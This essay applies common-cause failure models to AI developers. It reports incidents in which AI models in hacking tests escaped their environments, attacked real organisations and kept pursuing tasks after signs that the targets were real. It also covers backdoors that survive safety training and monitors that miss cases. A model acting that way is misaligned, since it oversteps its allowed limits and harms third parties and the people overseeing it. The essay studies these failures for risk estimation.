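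*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that four companies separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models, while one faulty test environment is evidence about a supplier. For estimating dependence, the incident looks like one common-cause event involving at least four developers. An analyst who counted it as four independent failures would overestimate how often such events occur and miss the dependence.

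The size of the group is unknown. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined to go into details when asked in August whether other clients were affected. Three developers were publicly known at the time, and Google became the fourth six weeks later. All four are among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, but no public list shows which of the other five used the same tests.

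The shared mistake also did not cause a breach in every test. Anthropic's first search found six runs with breaches among 141,006 in which its models might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. If every customer had this rate and the runs were independent, a customer with 5,000 runs would have a 19% chance of at least one breach, and a customer with 50,000 would have an 88% chance. This calculation is rough because four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, so they were not independent, and the total may include tests that Irregular did not build. But it shows how one faulty environment could cause breaches at the developers that ran the most tests and none at a developer that ran fewer.

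### How far the models were at fault

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the isolation controls were not set up as intended. By his account, the cause was an error at the contractor, and the coupling factor was that the developers shared that contractor. Better isolation would have prevented all of these breaches, and Anthropic agrees.

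Anthropic has nevertheless become less willing to blame the setup alone. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When Anthropic edited the record of the PyPI incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 usually continued anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

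If models from other companies have the same tendency, it is a second coupling factor, and a better contractor would not remove it. Two other incidents in 2026 give this idea some support. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran hacking exercises with internet access deliberately switched on so that the models could download tools. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused two, and another company's models caused the rest. OpenAI did not name the company, but Anthropic has acknowledged that UK AISI reported an incident with Claude Mythos 5. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of one of its own test environments and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

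| Incident | Developers involved | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's exercises | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | A test environment connected to the internet by mistake |
| UK AISI's exercises | OpenAI, Anthropic | A test environment with intended internet access and unclear limits on its use |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | No outside evaluator; the models escaped from OpenAI's own environment |

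SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating the Irregular and Hugging Face cases as one story, because a setup error caused one and the models exploited an unknown software flaw in the other. In all three rows, the models kept pursuing an assigned task beyond its intended limits. That suggests a common tendency, but every case was a hacking exercise in which the testers had told the models to attack something, often with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

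In one of the two events in the UK AISI case, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left exposed online. One company's failure created an opportunity for another's, which is different from a shared cause affecting both. None of the models of joint failure described so far represents this mechanism explicitly.

Shared suppliers can spread warnings as well as failures. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. In response, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, found its first three breaches the next day and on 27 July told Irregular, a contractor it shared with OpenAI. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about the breach in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's disclosure of one failure thus led to its discovery of another. UK AISI also paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*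 (2026) describes tighter internet controls and live monitoring that will apply to every developer it tests. A catastrophic failure might leave no time for this kind of correction.

### Competitive pressure

Competition is probably the most important environment factor for AI developers. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which is usually performance. They point out that building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010 would be safe, but that the safety tax is far too high for anyone to accept. The higher a precaution's safety tax, the more likely several competing developers are to skip it at about the same time.

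The Irregular incidents are modest evidence of this pressure. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a model and runs at least thousands of simulations in that time. Lahav's reference to time pressure fits that schedule, although the company had an interest in an explanation other than carelessness. Anthropic supports coordinating the pace of AI development, partly because safety research needs time to keep up with the models' capabilities.

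Competition affects all developers, but not equally. A rich company with a large lead can delay a release more easily than one that is trying to catch up. Competition is seldom enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, but it makes other causes more likely to do so, just as a tight maintenance budget at a plant would make many kinds of pump failure more common.

### Techniques that fail under the same conditions

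Developers usually combine several alignment techniques in the hope that if one fails, another will hold. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai ask whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions. If they always did, ten equally reliable techniques would protect a developer no better than one.

They compare seven techniques:

- RLHF.
- A version of RLHF in which an AI model does the rating, guided by written rules.
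- Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the result.
- Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
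- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but would not act on its own.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. Some failure modes are specific to one family of techniques. Debate, for example, works only if it is easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods. General failure modes, such as a high safety tax or a sudden jump in AI capabilities, could defeat very different techniques. A sudden jump is a problem because a technique that works up to some capability level may fail beyond it. Dung and Mai examine seven general failure modes and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of them, with notable variation.

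Their analysis is theoretical, so it does not give a correlation. They cite some experimental support from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. The trigger still worked after RLHF, further training on harmless examples, and training on attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A developer using all three methods would have had three safeguards fail against the same problem.

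The comparison concerns techniques within one system, but it is also relevant to the dependence between developers. Dung and Mai note that weak-to-strong generalization, methods based on a model's internals and both kinds of RLHF are easy to add to today's standard training. Iterated distillation and amplification assumes a different kind of training, as does debate, and Scientist AI would need a new design. Developers are therefore most likely to share the techniques that are easiest to combine.

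Suppose, for illustration, that a general condition has a 2% chance of arising and, if it does, makes every technique at every developer fail. Otherwise, techniques fail independently. Each technique's total chance of failure is 10%, including that 2%. A developer fails only if all its techniques do. The table applies the beta-factor formulas to ten developers.

| Techniques per developer | Each developer's failure probability (p) | Share from the general condition (beta) | At least one of ten fails | All ten fail |
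|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.20 | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.75 | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.97 | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Extra techniques greatly reduce the chance that any developer fails, but they don't change the chance that all ten fail. The remaining failures come almost entirely from the shared condition, so beta rises as each developer becomes safer. Beta could therefore be low for today's minor failures but much higher for the rarer failures that get past several layers of protection.

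The table also assumes that a technique can fail at one developer and work at another. If a technique instead failed at every developer that used it, ten developers with the same techniques would either all fail or all succeed. The chance that at least one fails would then equal the chance that all ten fail, which would be 10% with one technique, 2.7% with two and 2.1% with three.

### Differences that keep failures apart

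Even within Irregular's exercises, models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while an internal Anthropic research model stopped. According to Sabin, Gemini also stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. When Anthropic reran the research model from earlier points in its record, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

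Anthropic's later tests were more systematic. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If training can change the rate this much within one company in a single year, models from different companies could easily differ as much, and a developer whose model seldom behaved this way might avoid a mistake that the others shared. But all three models still failed fairly often, which is a reason not to rely on the difference.

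Safety practices also differ, as the Future of Life Institute's grades show, and a precaution that only some developers take can protect them from a shared cause of failure. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. Developers that rely on different monitors would probably miss different cases.

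Differences in capability can also keep developers from failing together. Irregular says the real website in its faulty exercise lacked common security measures, so most of the leading models could easily exploit it. A much weaker model in the same environment might have been unable to do any harm. Likewise, only a sufficiently capable system can cause a catastrophe. A lagging developer loses this protection when it catches up, and may then fail months after the leader.

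How developers release their models also affects what happens after someone finds a flaw. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, the numbers that define how a model works, so anyone can run a copy. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable models on servers they control or supervise, so they can add a filter or withdraw a model when a rival discovers a problem. No one can recall published weights. A flaw shared by all four developers' models could therefore cause lasting harm through some of them and only a temporary problem in others.

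### Which factors could reach every developer

Which AI developers belong in the same common-cause component group depends on the coupling factor.

| Coupling factor | Class | Developers a shared cause could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training methods, including RLHF | Hardware | Nearly all |
| Text from the public web | Hardware | Nearly all, with different filtering |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Hardware | The rival and its imitators |
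| Public software packages | Hardware | Those that install the faulty version |
| Chips and cloud services | Hardware | Customers of one supplier |
| Outside evaluators | Operation | Customers that ran the affected tests |
| Staff who change employers | Operation | Mostly companies that recruit from one another |
| Competition | Environment | Nearly all, in different degrees |

The factors that could affect nearly all developers have the least direct evidence about catastrophes. In one documented case, a contractor's mistake affected four developers. For standard training methods, the evidence consists of milder faults, such as flattery, and theoretical arguments that the techniques fail under some of the same conditions. Analysts therefore have a better basis for estimating how often subgroups fail together than how likely all ten developers are to do so.

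These groups also overlap. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all customers of Irregular, and Anthropic and OpenAI also have a history of shared staff. Two developers that share several factors are likely to have more correlated failures than other pairs. A developer that avoided Irregular and never hired from its rivals would still be exposed to any flaw in the training methods that nearly all developers use.

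## A full estimate for ten developers with several releases each

In the examples so far, each of the ten developers makes one attempt. Real developers release new systems every few months. One developer's releases have more in common with each other than with a rival's, because the same staff build and test them with the same methods. An estimate for several releases therefore needs three levels of cause: those affecting a single release, all of one developer's releases, and the whole industry.

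### Defining the attempt and the failure

Suppose ten developers each make five releases. Each release counts as one attempt, so n = 50. A release fails if it causes a catastrophe above the chosen threshold, such as 100 million deaths. Each release fails with probability p = 0.01.

An estimate needs to define catastrophe before giving its probability, because that probability is not interchangeable with an expected loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out this distinction. For example, a 1% chance of 100 million deaths has the same expected loss as a certain one million deaths. But if catastrophe means at least 100 million deaths, its probability is 1% in the first case and zero in the second.

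"All fail" could also mean either that all 50 releases fail or that each of the ten developers has at least one release that fails. The second event is more likely, and it may be more relevant to someone worried about many developers losing control of their systems at around the same time.

### Grouping the causes

Insurers have to group AI risks in a similar way, since one cause may trigger many claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, lists several causes that could affect many developers at once, including poisoned training data, prompts that defeat the safeguards of every model, and flaws in the protocols that nearly all agents use to connect to tools. It also notes that a single provider's models won't necessarily all fail at once, because providers maintain several model families that fail in different ways.

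The example splits each release's 1% as follows:

- An industry-wide cause, with probability u = 0.002, makes all 50 releases fail.
- A developer-wide cause, with probability v = 0.004 for each developer, makes all five of its releases fail.
- A release-specific cause, with probability w = 0.004 for each release, makes only that release fail.

These values are illustrative. There are 61 possible causes, one for the industry, ten for the developers and 50 for the releases, and they occur independently. Models in which separate shocks each affect a particular set of units are called common-shock models. Lagos and Ávila describe Marshall and Olkin's model as the canonical version. The beta-factor model is a simple common-shock model.

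A release's exact failure probability is 1 − 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.996, or 0.997%, which is slightly below 1% because two causes sometimes coincide. The difference is small enough to ignore here.

Like the earlier models, this one leaves out failures that spread from one developer to another.

### Calculating the joint probabilities

With d developers and m releases each, no release fails only if none of the causes occurs:

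any-failure probability = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v)^d (1 − w)^(dm).

In the example this is 1 − 0.998 × 0.996^10 × 0.996^50, or 21.5%. If the 50 releases were independent, it would be 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%.

All the releases fail if the industry-wide cause occurs. Otherwise, every developer must suffer either its own developer-wide cause or five separate release failures:

all-failure probability = u + (1 − u)[v + (1 − v)w^m]^d.

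The second term is far below one in a trillion, so the answer is 0.2%, the probability of the industry-wide cause. The chance that every developer has at least one failed release is also 0.2%, so the two meanings of "all fail" give the same result here.

Most of the fall from 39.5% to 21.5% comes from the developer-wide causes. A single developer has a 2.6% chance of at least one failed release. If the ten developers were independent, the chance of at least one failed release among them would be 22.9%. Including the industry-wide cause lowers this only to 21.5%.

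The any-failure equivalent of the 50 releases is ln(1 − 0.215) / ln(0.99), or about 24. When p is small, this is roughly the sum of the probabilities of all the causes divided by p:

(u + dv + dmw) / p = 0.2 + 4 + 20 = 24.2.

The release-specific causes contribute 20 of the 24, the developer-wide causes 4, and the industry-wide cause 0.2. The all-failure equivalent is ln(0.002) / ln(0.01), or about 1.35.

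### The nested design effect

The Kish effective number needs two correlations, since two releases from the same developer are more closely related than two from different developers. For small p, two releases from one developer both fail with probability of about u + v, and two releases from different developers both fail with probability of about u. The correlations are therefore approximately

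rho_within = (u + v) / p = 0.6

rho_between = u / p = 0.2.

Each release has m − 1 partners from the same developer and m(d − 1) from other developers, and adding their correlations gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) rho_within + m(d − 1) rho_between.

Medical and educational researchers use the same formula for trials with two layers of clustering. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives it for pupils in classrooms in schools. The ten developers are like ten classrooms in a single school, and each developer's five releases are like the five pupils in a classroom.

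In the example, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.2 = 12.4, so the effective number is 50 / 12.4 = 4.0. Adding releases from the same ten developers could not raise it above 4.2, and adding developers could not raise it above 5. Treating the 50 releases as 4 independent ones would give a 3.9% probability of at least one failure, less than a fifth of the model's 21.5%.

### Varying the inputs

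The next table varies p and the share of p due to the industry-wide cause. Developer-wide and release-specific causes each contribute half of the rest, as in the example. The row for a 20% share and p = 0.01 is the original calculation.

| Industry-wide share of p | Any fails, p = 0.001 | Any fails, p = 0.01 | Any fails, p = 0.1 | All fail, p = 0.001 | All fail, p = 0.01 | All fail, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
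| 0 | 3.0% | 26.0% | 95.4% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 25.8% | 95.2% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 21.5% | 91.5% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 14.4% | 79.2% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50 independent releases | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.5% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

At p = 0.001, raising the industry-wide share from zero to 20% lowers the any-failure probability by only about half a percentage point and raises the all-failure probability from effectively zero to 0.02%. As in the beta-factor model, the industry-wide cause accounts for almost all of the all-failure probability at every value of p in the table.

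For the any-failure probability, the split between developer-wide and release-specific causes matters more than the industry-wide share. With u at 0.002 and p at 0.01, the any-failure probability would be 7.9% if the remaining 0.008 were all developer-wide and 33.2% if it were all release-specific. The all-failure probability would be 0.2% either way. Evidence on whether a developer's successive releases tend to share a dangerous flaw would therefore narrow the any-failure estimate considerably.

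The all-failure probability depends instead on whether the industry-wide cause affects all ten developers. As in the beta-factor example, if the cause affected only five of them, with the same p, the any-failure probability would hardly change but the all-failure probability would fall almost to zero.

An analyst could then report ranges. If p is 1%, the industry-wide share is between 1% and 50%, and the rest is split in any way, the any-failure probability is between 5.4% and 39.2%, and the all-failure probability is between 0.01% and 0.5%. If p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the ranges widen to 0.5% to 99.5% for any failure and 0.001% to 5% for all failing. The any-failure probability therefore depends most on p. The all-failure probability is roughly p times the industry-wide share, so errors in the two matter equally.

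It also helps to report which conclusions do not depend on the inputs. Ghanem and Al-Bander do this for their AI auditors. Their estimate that a conventional internal audit surfaces 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see depends on two values they chose, but their finding that it surfaces none in half of the fault classes does not. In the example here, the all-failure probability matches the probability of the industry-wide cause across the table, but the 21.5% figure depends on every input.

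### One careless developer

Suppose nine developers have a failure probability of 0.1% per release and one has 10%. The average is 1.09%, close to the original 1%. The industry-wide cause cannot be more likely than the safest developer's total risk per release, so let its probability u be 0.0002, a fifth of a careful developer's risk. Developer-wide and release-specific causes again each account for half of each developer's remaining risk.

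| Case | At least one release fails | All 50 fail |
|---|---|---|
| All ten developers at 1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 10% | 28.0% | 0.02% |
| The same, but the nine halve their own risks | 27.2% | 0.02% |
| The same, but the careless one halves its own risk | 15.9% | 0.02% |
| The nine careful developers alone | 2.2% | 0.02% |

"Own risk" means the developer-wide and release-specific causes. The careless developer has a 26.5% chance of at least one failure, so nearly all of the 28.0% comes from it, and further precautions by the other nine would barely lower that figure. The all-failure probability, by contrast, depends on the careful developers.

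This assumes that every developer can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) starts from the same assumption in its model of an AI race. It gives each player an independent probability of causing a disaster and multiplies the players' chances of avoiding one. It also considers the case where only the winner can cause a disaster, so the total risk is the average of the players' risks, weighted by each player's chance of winning.

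If all ten developers were equally likely to win, the careless developer would raise the total risk to only 2.9% under that alternative. But carelessness may help a developer win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race model in which firms have an incentive to cut safety to improve their chances, which encourages their competitors to do the same. If the careless developer were certain to win, the risk would be 26.5%, nearly the same as when every developer can fail.

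### Published figures for several developers

No published forecast seems to both give a joint probability of catastrophe for several AI developers and support its assumption about dependence with evidence. Some publications state such an assumption, but their figures are scenarios or illustrations.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), gives the most detailed estimate. In his model, companies choose how fast to develop during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys everyone's stake. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

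Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. His main version assumes that the industry's total risk at a given speed does not depend on the number of companies, so more companies raise the risk only because each one races harder. In another version, each company adds a fixed risk of its own to the total. Total risk rises with each company from one to five, even though the companies may slow down.

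Both versions add the companies' hazard rates, meaning the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. This is equivalent to multiplying the companies' chances of avoiding a catastrophe, so their failures are independent once their speeds are fixed. If three equally risky companies have a total risk of 75%, each has a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe, since 1 − 0.63³ is 0.75. If a single shared cause accounted for all of their risk, each would have a 75% chance.

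Gan's results also show how a shared unknown would make companies' failures correlated. When he varies how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, the total risk with three racing companies is 89% if research is three-quarters as productive as in the main case and 44% if it is twice as productive. Someone who thought these two cases equally likely should estimate a correlation of about 0.13 between any two companies' failures, because the same unknown productivity affects them all.

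His model also shows that tables can mislead if they change the number of developers while keeping p fixed, because a new competitor can raise everyone's p by making them hurry. When one of three companies nearly stops capability research, its rivals slow down only partly, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. Removing almost all of the first company's risk would alone lower the total to about 61%, so the rivals' slowdown accounts for only about four points of the reduction.

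Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume instead that two firms share one disaster risk, which depends on how far the more capable firm has advanced beyond a safety threshold. The trailing firm adds no direct risk, so the number of firms would not indicate the level of danger. The independent, additive version of Gan's model would count the trailing firm's risk in full.

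David Krueger, an AI researcher, gives a simpler illustration in his post *marginal risk is bs*, which objects to companies justifying a risk by pointing out that others already take it. He argues that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%. He concedes in a footnote that this overstates the increase, because one catastrophe is enough and because the companies use similar technology, so if one company's system is unsafe, the others' may be too. The total would be 9.6% if the risks were independent and 1% if they were completely dependent. He adds that more developers could intensify competition.

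One reader replied with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone, and the first to do so has a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough. The probability of doom is then 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.3%, compared with 86.4% for two developers. The third developer adds less than three points because doom is already likely with two.

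In the example of 50 releases, where the risks are much smaller, an eleventh developer would raise the probability of at least one failure from 21.5% to 23.4%. That increase of 1.9 percentage points is not far below the developer's own 2.6% chance of failure. The argument that one more developer makes little difference is therefore much stronger when the existing risk is already very high.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum risk threshold that outside assessors would enforce. If the threshold were 5% for each company and ten companies reached it, the total risk would be 5% under complete dependence and 40% under independence. A regulator could keep the total at or below 5%, whatever the dependence, by limiting each company to 0.5%. A higher limit would require an assumption about dependence.

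### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody has measured p, and a single stated value can stand for very different beliefs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when people inside AI companies give a 10% chance of doom, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Suppose an analyst's estimate of 1% per release meant a one-in-eleven chance that p is 10% and otherwise a p of 0.1%. With the same 20% industry-wide share, the any-failure probability would be 10.5% instead of 21.5%. The all-failure probability would still be 0.2%, because it is proportional to p and the average of p has not changed. This shared-difficulty effect comes on top of the three levels of cause, so an analyst should ask for a distribution as well as an average.

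Releases also differ in risk. If a developer's release-specific risk doubled with each release while the average stayed at 0.4%, the probability of any failure would hardly change. But the fifth release would account for just over half of the developer's release-specific risk, so cancelling it would reduce the risk far more than cancelling the first.

The formulas also treat the number of attempts as fixed, although people may stop after a failure that they see and survive. For this reason, *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe, calls 1 − (1 − p)^n a naive model of the risk from several AI systems. It considers a developer that withdraws all its systems if it catches one competently trying to cause a catastrophe, and redeploys them only once it has a new approved safety case. A catastrophe then happens roughly when an attempt succeeds before the developer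 catches one.

Suppose that 50 independent releases go out one at a time, that a tenth of them try to cause a catastrophe, and that one try in ten succeeds. Each release still has p = 0.01. If nobody reacted to the failed tries, the any-failure probability would be 39.5%. If every developer withdrew its systems permanently after the first failed try, a catastrophe would happen only if the first try succeeded, so the probability would be 9.9%.

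The benefit depends on how often attempts fail. If only 2% of releases made an attempt but half of those succeeded, p would again be 0.01, and the same response would lower the probability of any failure only to 31.8%. The calculation also assumes that people notice every failed attempt and that rivals stop too. If one developer withdrew its systems while the other nine continued, it would prevent only its own later failures.
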